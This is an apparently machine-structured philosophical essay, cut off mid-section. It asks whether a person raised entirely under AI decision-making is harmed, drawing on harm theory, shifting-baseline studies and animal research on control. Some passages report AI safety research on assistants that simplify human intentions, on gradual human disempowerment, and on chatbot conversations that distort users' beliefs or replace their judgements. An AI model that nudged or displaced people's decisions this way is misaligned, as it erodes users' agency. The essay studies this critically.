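# Harm to people raised under AI delegation who never exercised agency

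## The case of people raised under full AI delegation

Human agency is the ability to form one's own aims, decide between options and act on the decision so that it shapes one's life. AI systems already make many small decisions for people, such as what to watch or buy next, and some writers on AI safety expect them to make most of the large ones too. Under full delegation, AI systems make and carry out nearly all of a person's consequential decisions, including what she studies, where she lives, what work she does and which medical treatment she has. An adult who delegates these decisions gives up agency she once had, while a child raised under full delegation never had it and may never want it. Whether the child is harmed depends on what harm is and what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about both.

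Three members of an imaginary family illustrate the question. Ada ran her own life until she was forty. She learned a trade and left it, married, moved twice, lost money on a shop and recovered. She then delegated her decisions to AI systems, which have made them ever since. Her son Ben delegated in adolescence, after a childhood of choosing friends and arguing about bedtimes but before making any decision that would have set the course of his life. Ada's granddaughter Cleo has lived under full delegation since infancy. The systems chose her food, lessons and companions, and later her occupation and home, and they chose well. Cleo is now thirty. She is healthy, enjoys her days and has no curiosity about what deciding for herself would be like. Nobody threatens or deceives her, and the systems work as their makers intended. Any harm to Cleo therefore can't be explained simply by secret misery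 or the prospect that the systems will fail.

At three, Cleo was in much the same position as any toddler, and few people think ordinary toddlers are unfortunate because others decide for them. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* does, however, describe lacking autonomy, "as children do", as a condition that invites sympathy, pity or possibly paternalism. Unlike most children, Cleo has not grown out of that condition.

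### What Cleo lacks

Running one's own life takes a developed capacity (weighing options, foreseeing results, living with a mistake), the opportunity to use it, and actual use. The capability approach, a theory of well-being and justice associated with Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, has terms for these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines capabilities as the things people can do or be if they so choose, and functionings as capabilities that people have realized. Nussbaum also distinguishes internal capabilities from combined ones (Robeyns (2014), in *[CA03] Unpacking functionings and capabilities, part 1*). In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes an essential capability as "internal formation" together with "external possibility".

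In the standard case, Cleo has never practised deciding, so she has not developed the capacity for agency. She also has no opportunity to exercise it, because the AI systems act before a choice reaches her. Without either, she never exercises agency. She keeps only her native potential, the capacities that her own constitution would have let her develop under suitable conditions.

In a milder case, Cleo has learned to decide and could take over at any moment by saying so, but never does. Nussbaum (2011) argues in *Creating Capabilities* that a decent society owes people opportunities that they "may or may not exercise in action". By that criterion, only the milder Cleo has what her society owes her. The criterion is for judging societies, so it doesn't settle whether either woman is harmed, but it shows why the two cases need separate treatment. If never deciding anything is bad for a person,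 it is bad for both women, but if the problem is having no opportunity to decide, only the standard Cleo has a complaint. The discussion below is about the standard Cleo unless it mentions the milder case by name.

### Where the scenario comes from

The worry entered AI safety research as a criticism of intent alignment, the field's goal of making AI systems do what people intend. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that people's intentions respond to their surroundings, which now include AI systems. A system built to satisfy intentions can therefore succeed by making them simpler and easier to predict, even if it never seeks power. In one of the paper's simulations, a human-like agent chooses among four actions with equal long-run rewards, while an AI helper slightly raises the value of whichever action it recommends. According to the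 paper's online summary, a nudge 1/200 the size of the random fluctuations was enough to make the agent choose one action almost exclusively. The agent also collected far more reward than it did without the helper. This is a toy model, and the summary calls the simulations "relatively trivial", but the result resembles Cleo's life, in which she is better served but has less to choose from.

Mitelut and colleagues also propose a measure of agency. A person's agency at time *t* is the sum

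$$F_t = \sum_i f(g_{i,t})$$

where each *g* is a goal open to her that would promote her well-being, and *f* scores the goal by its worth and by her ability to achieve it. To stop an AI system from trading away some goals for gains on others, they attach a penalty to any goal whose score falls from one step to the next. Ada's delegation would set off that penalty many times over. Cleo's would set off none, because a goal that was never open to her has no score to fall from. The measure registers only that her total has been low all along.

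A reader of the summary objected that preferring agency is a typical human value, so an AI system that learned human values would protect it. The reply was that human values are flexible and that biology sets no hard limit on how far they can shrink. The objection may hold for a system that learned from Ada, but one that learned from Cleo would have no such preference to learn.

Mitelut and colleagues ask whether people need real agency at all. Cells in a multicellular organism gave up their independence for a safer existence, and perhaps people could do the same. The researchers grant much of this argument, but ask who would have the right to make that choice and whether handing nearly all agency to AI could ever be safe. Neither question addresses the case of a contented person for whom the arrangement works.

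*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) moved the discussion from individuals to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people's labour and thought, and that they will serve people less well once AI supplies both. Much of the paper concerns outcomes in which people can no longer meet basic needs, but it is less certain how bad a relative disempowerment would be, in which people stay prosperous. It describes an economy that people no longer steer as "an enormous loss of human potential", even if nobody's quality of life fell. It considers a culture made and filtered mostly by AI "not obviously bad in and of itself", though people would be less able to correct its course. It adds in a note that many past cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.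 These passages describe a loss of potential for humanity as a whole, which does not imply that any particular person is worse off.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, comes closest to Cleo. Krook imagines an AI that has no conflict with human interests and acts for people's good, like a guardian under a conservatorship, in which a court transfers a person's decisions to someone else. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, nevertheless groups Krook's paper with that of Kulveit and colleagues. People under Krook's AI are trapped, because they can either decide for themselves and do worse or submit and do better. Krook compares those who submit to the "happy slaves" of American pro-slavery writers such as George Fitzhugh and James Henry Hammond, who defended slavery on the ground that enslaved people were content. Krook answers them with Frederick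 Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy.

The comparison with slavery gives Krook's argument less support than it needs. Douglass was correcting a false report of how enslaved people felt, whereas Cleo's contentment is real by stipulation. Krook also assumes from the start that nothing can compensate for the loss of autonomy, but Cleo has not lost autonomy. Slavery was also a monstrous wrong whatever anyone felt about it, so the revulsion the comparison provokes may be a response to that wrong and tell us little about well-being.

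### What counts as harm

*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) distinguishes suffering harm from harming. In its opening example, Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose. Bob suffers harm because he is in a harmed condition, and Ann harms him by bringing that condition about. The basic question for Cleo is whether she suffers harm. If she does, someone may have harmed her, perhaps the adults who enrolled her or the firms that built the systems. Possibly nobody in particular did, since a society can drift into an arrangement that no one chose.

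*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) draws the same distinction and adopts another, between extrinsic and intrinsic harm, from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Smoking is extrinsically harmful because it leads to lung cancer, while pain is intrinsically harmful because being in pain is itself bad for a person. Cleo's inability to run a household for even a week would be extrinsically harmful if the systems went down, but in the case as described they never do. For her to have been harmed, her life must therefore either contain something bad in itself or lack something that would have been good for her.

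A pro tanto harm is a harm in one respect, while an overall harm is what remains after weighing all the gains and losses. In Unruh's example, a footballer twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The goal and the bonus pay may leave her better off overall, but the twisted ankle is still a pro tanto harm. Cleo's upbringing could likewise harm her in one respect and still leave her better off than Ada, since Cleo has no failed shop and all her illnesses are caught early. Someone who thinks Cleo suffers a pro tanto harm can therefore consistently think that the adults around her chose well.

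Harm also does not imply wrongdoing. Unruh describes a lorry driver who takes every precaution and runs over a child who jumps into the road. The driver harms the child but may deserve no blame. Wrongs without harm seem possible too. A neighbour who reads Cleo's letters and does nothing with what he learns has wronged her, arguably without making her life go any worse. So a finding that Cleo suffers harm would not by itself show that anyone did wrong, nor would it entitle anyone to force her out of the arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* says that theories of well-being have no direct moral implications, so one can think a way of life is bad for people and still oppose all interference with it.

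The main theories of well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it, treat agency very differently. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, so agency matters only for the pleasure it brings, and Cleo has pleasure without it. Desire theorists hold that well-being is the fulfilment of a person's desires, so agency is good for those who want it. Cleo does not want it, although some versions of the theory consider what she would want if she were fully informed. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure or desire. Some of them include autonomy, so on their view Cleo lacks one good however many others she has. Perfectionists explain such lists by human nature, holding that things are good for us because they perfect what we are. If reasoning about how to live is part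 of that nature, Cleo's undeveloped capacity for it is in itself a shortfall in her well-being.

PhilPapers' *Well-Being* describes the deeper disagreement between subjective and objective theorists. Subjective theorists hold that something is good for a person only if she has a favourable attitude toward it, or would have one under idealized conditions. Objective theorists deny this. Cleo has no such attitude toward running her own life, and people who disagree about her tend to divide between these two views.

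### The argument that Cleo suffers no harm

The case that Cleo suffers no harm consists of six reasons. Each combines a fact about her, or about people like her, with a principle about harm.

1. Cleo does not mind. She feels no frustration at leaving decisions to the systems, and what a person does not mind is not bad for her.
2. She lost nothing. Harm is a change for the worse, and she never had a better condition to fall from.
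3. She is not badly off. She has health, company, comfort and contentment, and a person who has all of these is not in a bad state by any reasonable standard.
4. Her condition is normal. Everyone her age lives as she does, and it is no misfortune to lack what nobody has, just as it is no misfortune for a human being to lack wings.
5. She is glad of it. As an adult she approves of her upbringing, and nobody is better placed to judge.
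6. Later generations would not otherwise have existed. Once the systems arrange who meets whom, they also influence which children are born, and people who owe their existence to delegation can hardly complain that it made them worse off.

The appeal to existence covers people whose conception depended on the arrangement, such as Cleo's grandchildren, but not Cleo herself. She was already born when the adults around her chose her upbringing, so she could have had a different childhood. A person can also not mind something without being glad of it, because she may never have thought about it.

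Most of the facts on the list are stipulated, so the dispute is mainly about the principles. One exception is the claim that Cleo is not badly off, which a perfectionist would reject. How much the defender has to show also depends on what harm is. If harm is just a change for the worse, the fact that Cleo lost nothing is enough to settle the matter. If people can be harmed in several ways, each reason rules out at most some of them, and a critic needs only one that none of the reasons rules out.

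Ada's case is a useful check on the list. She is as content as Cleo, as well provided for and as glad of the arrangement, and her way of life is now just as normal. The appeal to existence applies to neither woman, and of the other five reasons, only the claim that she lost nothing holds for Cleo but not for Ada. Anyone who relies on that claim has to say that Ada is harmed after forty years of running her own life, while Cleo is unharmed because she never ran hers. Ben, who gave up a half-developed capacity, would fall somewhere in between. Ada is also the only one of the three who can compare the two ways of living from adult memory.

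## How losses become invisible across generations

Ada can compare the two ways of living only while she remembers the first. Once her generation has died, everyone will have grown up with AI systems making the decisions, and most people will probably assume that human life was always roughly like that. If agency was worth having, a large loss will have gone unnoticed. Researchers have studied this mainly among people who fish for a living, and they call it a shifting baseline. Each generation takes the conditions of its youth as normal, so it doesn't notice long declines.

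### Pauly's fisheries and Kahn's children

In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this problem shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists judged fish stocks against the levels they found when their careers began, and disregarded earlier declines. By the time their successors started work, stocks had fallen further, and the lower level became the new standard. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) point out in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* that fishers had shown a similar pattern much earlier. In 1903 the Australian fisheries official H. C. Dannevig reported that fishers' views on the supply of Murray cod changed evenly with age, from younger fishers who thought it was the same as before to older ones who thought it was falling off.

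The psychologist Peter Kahn applied the idea to childhood instead of careers. In *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, Kahn (2026) holds that people form their idea of a normal natural world from their childhood surroundings, so each generation accepts a poorer world than the last. The idea came partly from interviews with children in Houston, Texas, which was among the most polluted cities in the United States. Many of the children understood what air pollution was but did not believe Houston had a problem with it, because they had no cleaner air to compare it with. Kahn's version fits Cleo better than Pauly's does, because she formed her idea of ordinary life in the nursery and not on entering a profession.

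Papworth and colleagues (2009) distinguish two kinds of forgetting that can shift a baseline. Generational amnesia occurs when older people do not pass on what they experienced. Personal amnesia occurs when people who lived through a change forget it and believe things were always as they are now. Cleo may be a case of generational amnesia. Ada is at risk of personal amnesia, because after decades of delegation she may remember her first forty years as more guided than they were.

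The steps can be small and still add up. Suppose each generation loses 20% of what it inherited and takes the remainder as normal. Of an original 100 units, 80 remain after one step, 64 after two, 51 after three and 41 after four:

$$(1 - 0.2)^4 = 0.4096$$

Nobody has witnessed a fall of more than 20%, yet 59% of the original is gone. Someone who also believes her parents' account of the step before hers knows of only a 36% fall. The drops also shrink in absolute terms, from 20 units at the first step to about 10 at the fourth, so the last generation sees the smallest decline.

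Ada's family lost its agency faster than this, almost all of it in two steps, with Ben in between. Ada is still alive and can describe what came before, but evidence from fishing communities suggests that living witnesses often don't keep later generations from forgetting.

### Tests among fishers and townspeople

In 2005 Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published a survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. When asked which species and fishing sites had been depleted, old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers appreciated that large fish had ever been common, although people who remembered that time worked the same waters.

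Results elsewhere are similar. Veneroni and Fernandes (2021), in *Fishers' knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea*, asked fishers which commercial species had declined. Novices named 2.5 on average, experienced fishers 3.7 and veterans 5.4. Asked about seabed invertebrates, such as starfish and sponges, 46% of novices said that none had declined, while every veteran named at least one that had. However, experience accounted for only about 17% of the variation in the number of species named, so fishers with similar experience still differed a good deal.

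These results are hard to interpret. A veteran who names more depleted species may have been at sea for more of the depletion, and a novice who names fewer does not necessarily think that the present state is how things ought to be. Best-ever catches are also hard to compare, because someone with forty years of fishing has had more days on which to be lucky. Luck could explain a small gap but is unlikely to explain a 25-fold one.

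Papworth and colleagues proposed conditions that a study should meet before researchers conclude that a baseline has shifted. The environment must have changed, and what people report must be consistent with the biological record. Generational amnesia is then a reasonable explanation if perceptions differ by age or experience, while personal amnesia is a reasonable explanation if people who lived through the change believe that past conditions were the same as today's.

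Records of past conditions are often missing. Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024) describes a project in which researchers interviewed more than 150 fishers and fishmongers in three age groups. The older fishers recalled a median best catch of 200 kilograms, and the groups differed markedly. The researchers relied on memory because the official data came from a single beach, so there is little to check the memories against. British birds are better documented. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones and colleagues (2020) used large online questionnaires about ten UK species and reported evidence of a shift. Three of the same researchers later studied managers of nature reserves and, according to Alleway and colleagues, found little or no effect on perceptions.

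The broadest evidence is a systematic review by Soga and Gaston (2024), *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*. It covers 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages perceive environmental conditions. Thirteen measures gave unclear or conflicting results. In 55 of the other 64 (86%), older people held the higher baseline, meaning they remembered a healthier environment or reported more deterioration. If either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. The pattern was strongest for depleted natural resources (22 of 23 measures) and weaker for climate change (24 of 31).

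Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result but not its size or statistical significance, because the studies differed too much to pool. Every study compared young and old people at one moment instead of following a population over time to see whether its idea of what is normal declined, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the generations. Studies of fishers that found no effect of age may also have gone unpublished. Roughly four fifths of the measures concern fishers, farmers and others whose living depends directly on nature, who have more reason than most people to keep track of it.

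*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) compares people's beliefs about environmental change with official records in Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin in north-eastern China. The number of fish species in the Songhua River there fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020 after restoration and restocking. Gao and colleagues asked 1,018 people about the district's green space, water quality and fish, and most judged the changes correctly. How long respondents had known the place predicted how much they knew about it, but their age did not. These results complicate a purely generational explanation of how losses are forgotten. Some people who had been there before the recovery began said only that things had improved. They had forgotten the decline, which Gao and colleagues class as personal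 amnesia.

The interviews in Harbin also show how people learn, or fail to learn, about a past they did not experience. A 22-year-old student who had moved in after the development knew about the old grassland and bungalows because a classmate's family came from there. A 55-year-old electrician was confident that the site had never had any nature or inhabitants, although it had held a large marsh, farmland and several communities. People can know about such a past if someone tells them and they listen, and Cleo could learn about Ada's life in the same way.

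### What the silence of Cleo's generation is worth

Someone defending Cleo's upbringing might point out that nobody her age reports having lost anything. The reply is that nobody would report it in either case. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first, so the weight of the silence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{nobody notices a loss} \mid \text{there was none})}{P(\text{nobody notices a loss} \mid \text{there was one})}$$

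If baselines shift reliably, people who have lost something are nearly as likely to stay silent as people who have lost nothing. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so their silence supports neither side. In the Gulf of California, the fact that young fishers missed nothing would have been very poor evidence that grouper had always been scarce.

The ratio is close to 1 for only some kinds of loss. People with too little food feel hungry whether or not they know how their grandparents ate. When baselines shift, people can miss losses that are detectable only by comparison, but they are much less likely to miss losses that hurt. So the silence of Cleo's contemporaries is still decent evidence that they are not suffering, though that is already a premise of the case.

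This removes a piece of evidence against a loss, but it gives the critic of Cleo's upbringing no evidence for one. Baselines can also rise. In Soga and Gaston's review, younger people held the higher baseline in nine measures. Most of those results were not statistically significant, but researchers have rarely looked for the effect. A defender of delegation could say that Cleo's baseline has risen. Cleo takes it for granted that her work suits her and that her illnesses are caught early, and she has no idea how often people of Ada's generation chose badly and suffered for it. Her attitudes fit this account as well as they fit the claim that she has lost something. Choosing between the two requires deciding whether agency was worth more than what replaced it. Studying baselines can't settle that, or whether a condition that everyone shares can be a misfortune for anyone.

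Cleo might also know what came before and still be indifferent to it. Suppose Ada has told her everything, she has read the novels and biographies of people who ran their own lives, and she knows roughly how many decisions an adult made in a year in 2020. She finds it interesting, as one might find medieval farming interesting, and goes back to her day. The mechanism does not explain her indifference, because her baseline has not shifted in the sense that matters. A critic who still wants to discount that indifference needs another explanation for it, such as that people stop wanting what they have never been able to have.

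### From fish to agency

The fisheries research works as well as it does because people can count fish. A conservationist and a trawler owner may disagree about what to do, but they can agree that the number of species fell from 79 to 34. Agency has no such unit. One could count the share of house moves, job changes and medical treatments that people decided on for themselves, and that share would drop to almost nothing between Ada and Cleo. This count would satisfy the first of Papworth's conditions, that something really has changed, but it would not measure agency very well, because a person choosing among forty nearly identical phone contracts makes plenty of decisions and hardly shapes her life. The formula that Mitelut and colleagues propose avoids this problem by scoring each goal open to a person for its worth, but those scores depend on the disputed value judgement.

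Most people involved with grouper would also like there to be more of them. It is less clear that more agency is always better, and few patients want to set the dose of their own anaesthetic. Some abilities have declined without much regret. In *What I Didn’t Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, a paper on why people blame new technology for the failings of the young, the psychologists John Protzko and Jonathan Schooler recall Socrates' complaint that writing would make learners forgetful, because they would rely on written characters instead of their own memories. He may well have been right, since few people now can recite an epic. But readers today can easily find out what trained memories used to do, and hardly any would give up books to have one.

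Agency in general differs from memory, although the comparison may hold for particular decisions. A person who cannot recite Homer can still consider whether she would like to learn, but Cleo would need agency to consider whether to develop it, and she has never had any. Young fishers in the Gulf of California had a mistaken idea of the past, but they could still assess a catch. The analogy with fish may therefore understate how hard it is for Cleo to see her own situation.

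A baseline also needs a starting point, and the 100 units in the worked example were arbitrary. Alleway and colleagues stress that whoever sets a baseline decides when things begin to matter. They warn of "nostalgic pasts", pristine landscapes that people imagine after being shocked by present changes. Colonial powers used the idea of pristine land to portray Indigenous peoples as primitive or destructive and to justify taking their territory. Ada's freedom in her first forty years was not the natural human condition either. In many earlier societies, parents arranged marriages and sons took up their fathers' trades, so her youth looks more like a peak than a norm. People in those societies still managed their own households and work, so Cleo has less agency than they did, but the gap is smaller than the one between her and Ada. A generation convinced that its own freedom was the natural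 human condition might also easily regard people like Cleo as damaged and ignore what they say.

### Applications to AI

Several versions of this idea appear in recent writing about AI, though usually not under Pauly's or Kahn's name for it. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, argues that people born before the mid-1990s are the last to have grown up in an analogue world, where they learned to think without constant digital help. Of those growing up with AI, she writes, "Their normal will be what we leave them." Walther forecasts that within two decades no leader will remember that earlier way of learning. By her own dates this is too soon, because people born in 1990 will then be in their mid-fifties, a common age for leaders. The forecast is more plausible for the second half of the century.

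Rosalie Day, who co-founded a company that provides digital tools for clinical research, makes a related forecast in one of the essays by Day, Jackson and Cascio in *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*. Day thinks that if current trends continue, future generations may accept displacement by AI as their lot in life, and most people will respond with "a despondent shrug". The futurist Jamais Cascio expects distressing conditions to become familiar and then banal. Only Cascio's forecast comes close to describing a shifting baseline, because people who shrug despondently have, unlike Cleo, resigned themselves to something they still know is wrong.

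In *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2026), Marvin Starominski-Uehara, who teaches at Temple University Japan, describes students who start by heavily revising text that AI drafts for them. Later they accept arguments they have not thought through, and eventually they cannot tell their own views from the generated ones. The change is so gradual that many do not notice it. Because it happens within a single person, it is closer to personal amnesia than to generational amnesia. In the cases the essay treats as most disturbing, however, the students know they depend on AI and feel unable to stop. These are one teacher's observations, with no comparison group or measurements.

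None of these writers reports testing this. The nearest equivalent of the fisheries surveys would ask people of different ages how much of their own lives people normally decide, then check the answers against a record of what people used to decide. That record would be hard to get, and without it researchers could not tell whether the young had forgotten something or the old were imagining it.

### The baselines of the old

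Older people have long said that the young are getting worse. *Kids these days* (Protzko and Schooler, 2019) investigated this belief in five preregistered studies with 3,458 American adults. Participants thought that young people were declining in intelligence, enjoyment of reading and respect for elders. They were especially likely to see a decline where they scored high. Authoritarian people were the most likely to see a decline in respect for elders, intelligent people a decline in intelligence, and well-read people a decline in enjoyment of reading. Traits unrelated to a complaint did not predict it.

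Protzko and Schooler offer two explanations. People notice others' shortcomings in whatever they are good at themselves, and they project their present qualities onto the young people they remember. A well-read woman of fifty, for example, remembers her classmates as keener readers than they were, so today's teenagers seem worse by comparison. In *Kids These Days*, UC Santa Barbara's report on the research, Protzko calls this a mental trick that happens anew in each generation. Of the three beliefs, the one about intelligence is the most clearly wrong, because UC Santa Barbara notes that intelligence test scores have risen from one generation to the next.

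Protzko and Schooler's later paper, *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* (2022), comes closer to agency. They asked 1,264 American adults to compare today's children with the children of their own youth on ten traits. Older respondents judged today's children more harshly on nine of the traits, including self-sufficiency. Respondents' own self-sufficiency did not predict whether they saw a decline in it, contrary to what the earlier studies would suggest. That null result is hard to trust, however, because the paper's list of questions seems to have its headings swapped, with "I rarely depend on anyone else to get things done" under entitlement.

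Shifting baselines lead young people to underestimate a decline, while the bias that Protzko and Schooler describe leads older people to exaggerate or imagine one. A survey in which older people report more decline than younger people could therefore reflect either bias or both. Soga and Gaston recognize this problem, but they reply that almost all the studies they reviewed come from places where the environment really was deteriorating, so false memories are unlikely to explain much of the result. That is a good answer for fish, but nobody can yet show a similar decline in agency, so readers may suspect that forecasts like Walther's are the latest version of Socrates's complaint about writing.

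Ada is in a better position than the typical complaining elder because the case stipulates that Cleo makes almost no decisions, so Ada does not have to infer this from memory. The bias can still distort her estimate of what the decisions were worth. She may remember choosing her trade after careful thought when she followed a friend into it, and credit her recovery from the failed shop to judgement when it was mostly luck. She was also good at running her life, or believes that she was, and people tend to see decline in the things they are good at. Her view should carry some weight because she has tried both arrangements and Cleo has not. But she began delegating after forty years of making her own decisions, so she does not know what it is like to grow up as Cleo did.

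## Whether people raised with little control fail to miss it

The case stipulates that Cleo is content, but a reader may doubt that a real person with her upbringing would be. Suppose that people who never decide anything in childhood grow up timid in unfamiliar places. Cleo would not connect her timidity to her upbringing, because she has no idea what she would have been like otherwise. So she would mind some effects of lacking agency without missing agency itself.

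Nobody has yet grown up under full delegation, so the evidence is indirect. It would be unethical to deprive children of control as an experiment, but researchers have done something similar with monkeys.

### Monkeys that controlled their food

Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986), in *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, report on 20 infant rhesus monkeys that lived in five groups of four from their second month. Two groups, the Masters, had devices they could operate to get food, water and treats. Two more groups, the Yoked monkeys, had the same devices, but theirs did nothing. Whenever a Master monkey got an item from a device, a Yoked group received the same item at the same moment. The Master and Yoked monkeys therefore differed only in whether their own actions brought the items. The fifth group grew up in a standard laboratory cage, without the devices or the variety of treats.

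Testing began in the second half of the monkeys' first year. The Masters showed less fear of a mechanical toy robot than the Yoked monkeys did and explored a playroom more. When the researchers separated monkeys from their companions, the two groups reacted alike unless they had a chance to do something about it, in which case the Masters coped better.

On most measures, however, the Yoked monkeys did not differ from those in the standard cage. Mineka and colleagues therefore attribute their results to a benefit from having control and not to damage from the uncontrollable deliveries. But a standard laboratory cage also gives a monkey little to control, and the experiment had no group that grew up climbing and foraging in the wild. The result is also some evidence against the view that good provision is enough, since the Yoked monkeys got more treats than the standard group but did no better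 on most measures.

*Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses* (Roma, Champoux and Suomi, 2006) describes a similar experiment with 12 infant monkeys. For 12 weeks, some got treats in their home cage by pressing a lever, while the others got treats whatever they did. The two groups had similar baseline levels of cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress. At five months, the researchers put the monkeys in an unfamiliar place, sometimes in groups and sometimes alone. The monkeys that had controlled their treats were more active and had smaller cortisol responses, but only when they were alone.

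As far as cortisol can show, the monkeys without control were no more stressed in their home cages than the others, so someone who saw them only there would have had little reason to suspect a difference. Similarly, Cleo's family sees her only in a life that AI systems have arranged to suit her. Her contentment may be genuine and still depend on the systems never leaving her alone somewhere unfamiliar.

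Both experiments were small. Mineka and colleagues had only two groups of Masters and two of Yoked monkeys, so one unusually nervous group could have shifted the averages. But the findings agree in direction. The experiments began in the monkeys' second month, so those without control had no earlier period of greater control to remember, yet they were later more fearful or less active than the monkeys with control. This supports the modest conclusion that a lack of control can harm an animal that has no memory of control. If everyone in a generation were harmed in the same way, a shifting baseline would make the harm hard to notice.

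### Passivity as the default

The best-known research on control concerns unpleasant events. In the 1960s the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was paired with one in the first, and its shocks stopped only when its partner pressed the panel. Later the researchers put both groups, and a third that had received no shocks, in a box where the dogs could end a shock by jumping a low barrier. Only dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to learn to jump. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference, and called the condition learned helplessness.

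On that theory, Cleo would have reason to worry, however kind her upbringing. According to the theory, helplessness arose when outcomes did not depend on actions, whether the outcomes were good or bad. Maier and Seligman even predicted that food an animal received regardless of its behaviour would interfere with later learning.

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation of learned helplessness. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the revised theory, which rests mainly on work with rats. In this theory, prolonged adversity produces passivity without any learning, by strongly activating brainstem cells that release serotonin. To avoid becoming passive, an animal has to detect that it has control. When turning a wheel ends a shock, a region of the rat's prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits the brainstem cells. The experience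 also alters the circuit, so that later shocks have less effect even if the rat can't stop them. Rats that had control over shocks in adolescence were still protected eight weeks later, in adulthood.

The protection depends on detecting control, not just having it. When researchers silenced the prefrontal region, rats learned as quickly as usual to turn the wheel but were later as helpless as rats that had no control. When researchers activated the region with a drug during inescapable shocks, the rats were later protected.

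The revised theory gives no reason to expect Cleo to be passive or miserable, because she has not been through prolonged adversity. It does suggest she would cope badly with it. Baratta and colleagues add that activating the circuit gave rats lasting protection only if something unpleasant was happening at the time. They infer that a person who experiences only positive events may be unable to build this protection. If so, Cleo would have lacked it even if she had chosen all her pleasures herself. A child who falls off a skateboard and works out why experiences both adversity and some control over it.

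Some of the benefit may come from hardship alone. *Nonlinear relationship between early life stress exposure and subsequent resilience in monkeys* compares young monkeys exposed to different numbers of early stressors. In an unfamiliar place, those exposed to one or two clung less to their mothers, explored objects more and had smaller rises in cortisol than those exposed to fewer or more. AI systems raising a child could presumably arrange mild hardships in suitable amounts while still making all her decisions. If resilience is what matters, agency is one way to get it, and a capable system might find others. An argument that agency would be good for Cleo no matter how resilient she became needs a basis other than resilience.

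The rat findings also may not apply directly to people. Control did not protect female rats, which turned the wheel as well as males did but relied on a brain system for habits. Once researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, control protected females too. Baratta and colleagues say it is unknown whether anything similar holds for humans. Control also made no difference to the rats' immediate hormonal stress response or their loss of interest in sugar after the shocks. The learning failure that prompted this research wore off within two or three days, whereas Cleo's upbringing lasted for years.

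Experiments with shocks are a poor match for a life in which good things arrive without effort. Experiments that gave pigeons free food are a closer match. In the early 1970s some researchers suggested that free food made pigeons lazy, while working for food made them industrious. Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck tested this and found that earlier experience made little difference to how pigeons learned to peck a key. Pigeons that had received free food did eventually peck less than untrained ones, but so did pigeons that had learned to press a treadle for food, as long as the treadle was still there. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that other responses were competing with pecking, and that the birds had not become lazy. These results give little support to the idea that Cleo's easy life would weaken her will to act.

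### How far a lever resembles a life

None of these animals made a decision comparable to choosing a career or a spouse. According to the review *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, most research on control has tested whether animals can start or stop something, not whether they can choose between options. A baby has this kind of control when its cry brings a bottle.

Cleo may have had plenty of control in this sense. If the AI systems respond to what she asks for, her actions have effects, and she resembles a Master monkey even though she makes no decision that shapes her life. If they supply everything before she asks, she is closer to a Yoked monkey. In the standard case, the systems act before she faces a choice, so she is closer to a Yoked monkey, at least for large decisions. A designer could apply the monkey experiments by making the systems wait for a baby to reach or cry. That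 would probably remove some of the harms found in the monkeys and still leave the child without agency.

A system that anticipates everything gives Cleo what she wants when she wants it, whereas a Yoked monkey got a treat when another monkey had worked for one. The Masters both controlled their treats and got them when they wanted them, so the researchers couldn't tell which of these made them bolder. Separating the two would take another group, whose keepers watched each monkey closely and handed over the treat just before it reached for the lever. That group would be the nearest animal equivalent of Cleo, but neither experiment included such a group.

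### People who use AI now

Studies of AI users don't require generalising from monkeys to people, but their subjects learned to make decisions before they began delegating them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind. Some users had the chatbot write their romantic messages word for word, and some asked it whether to shower or eat first.

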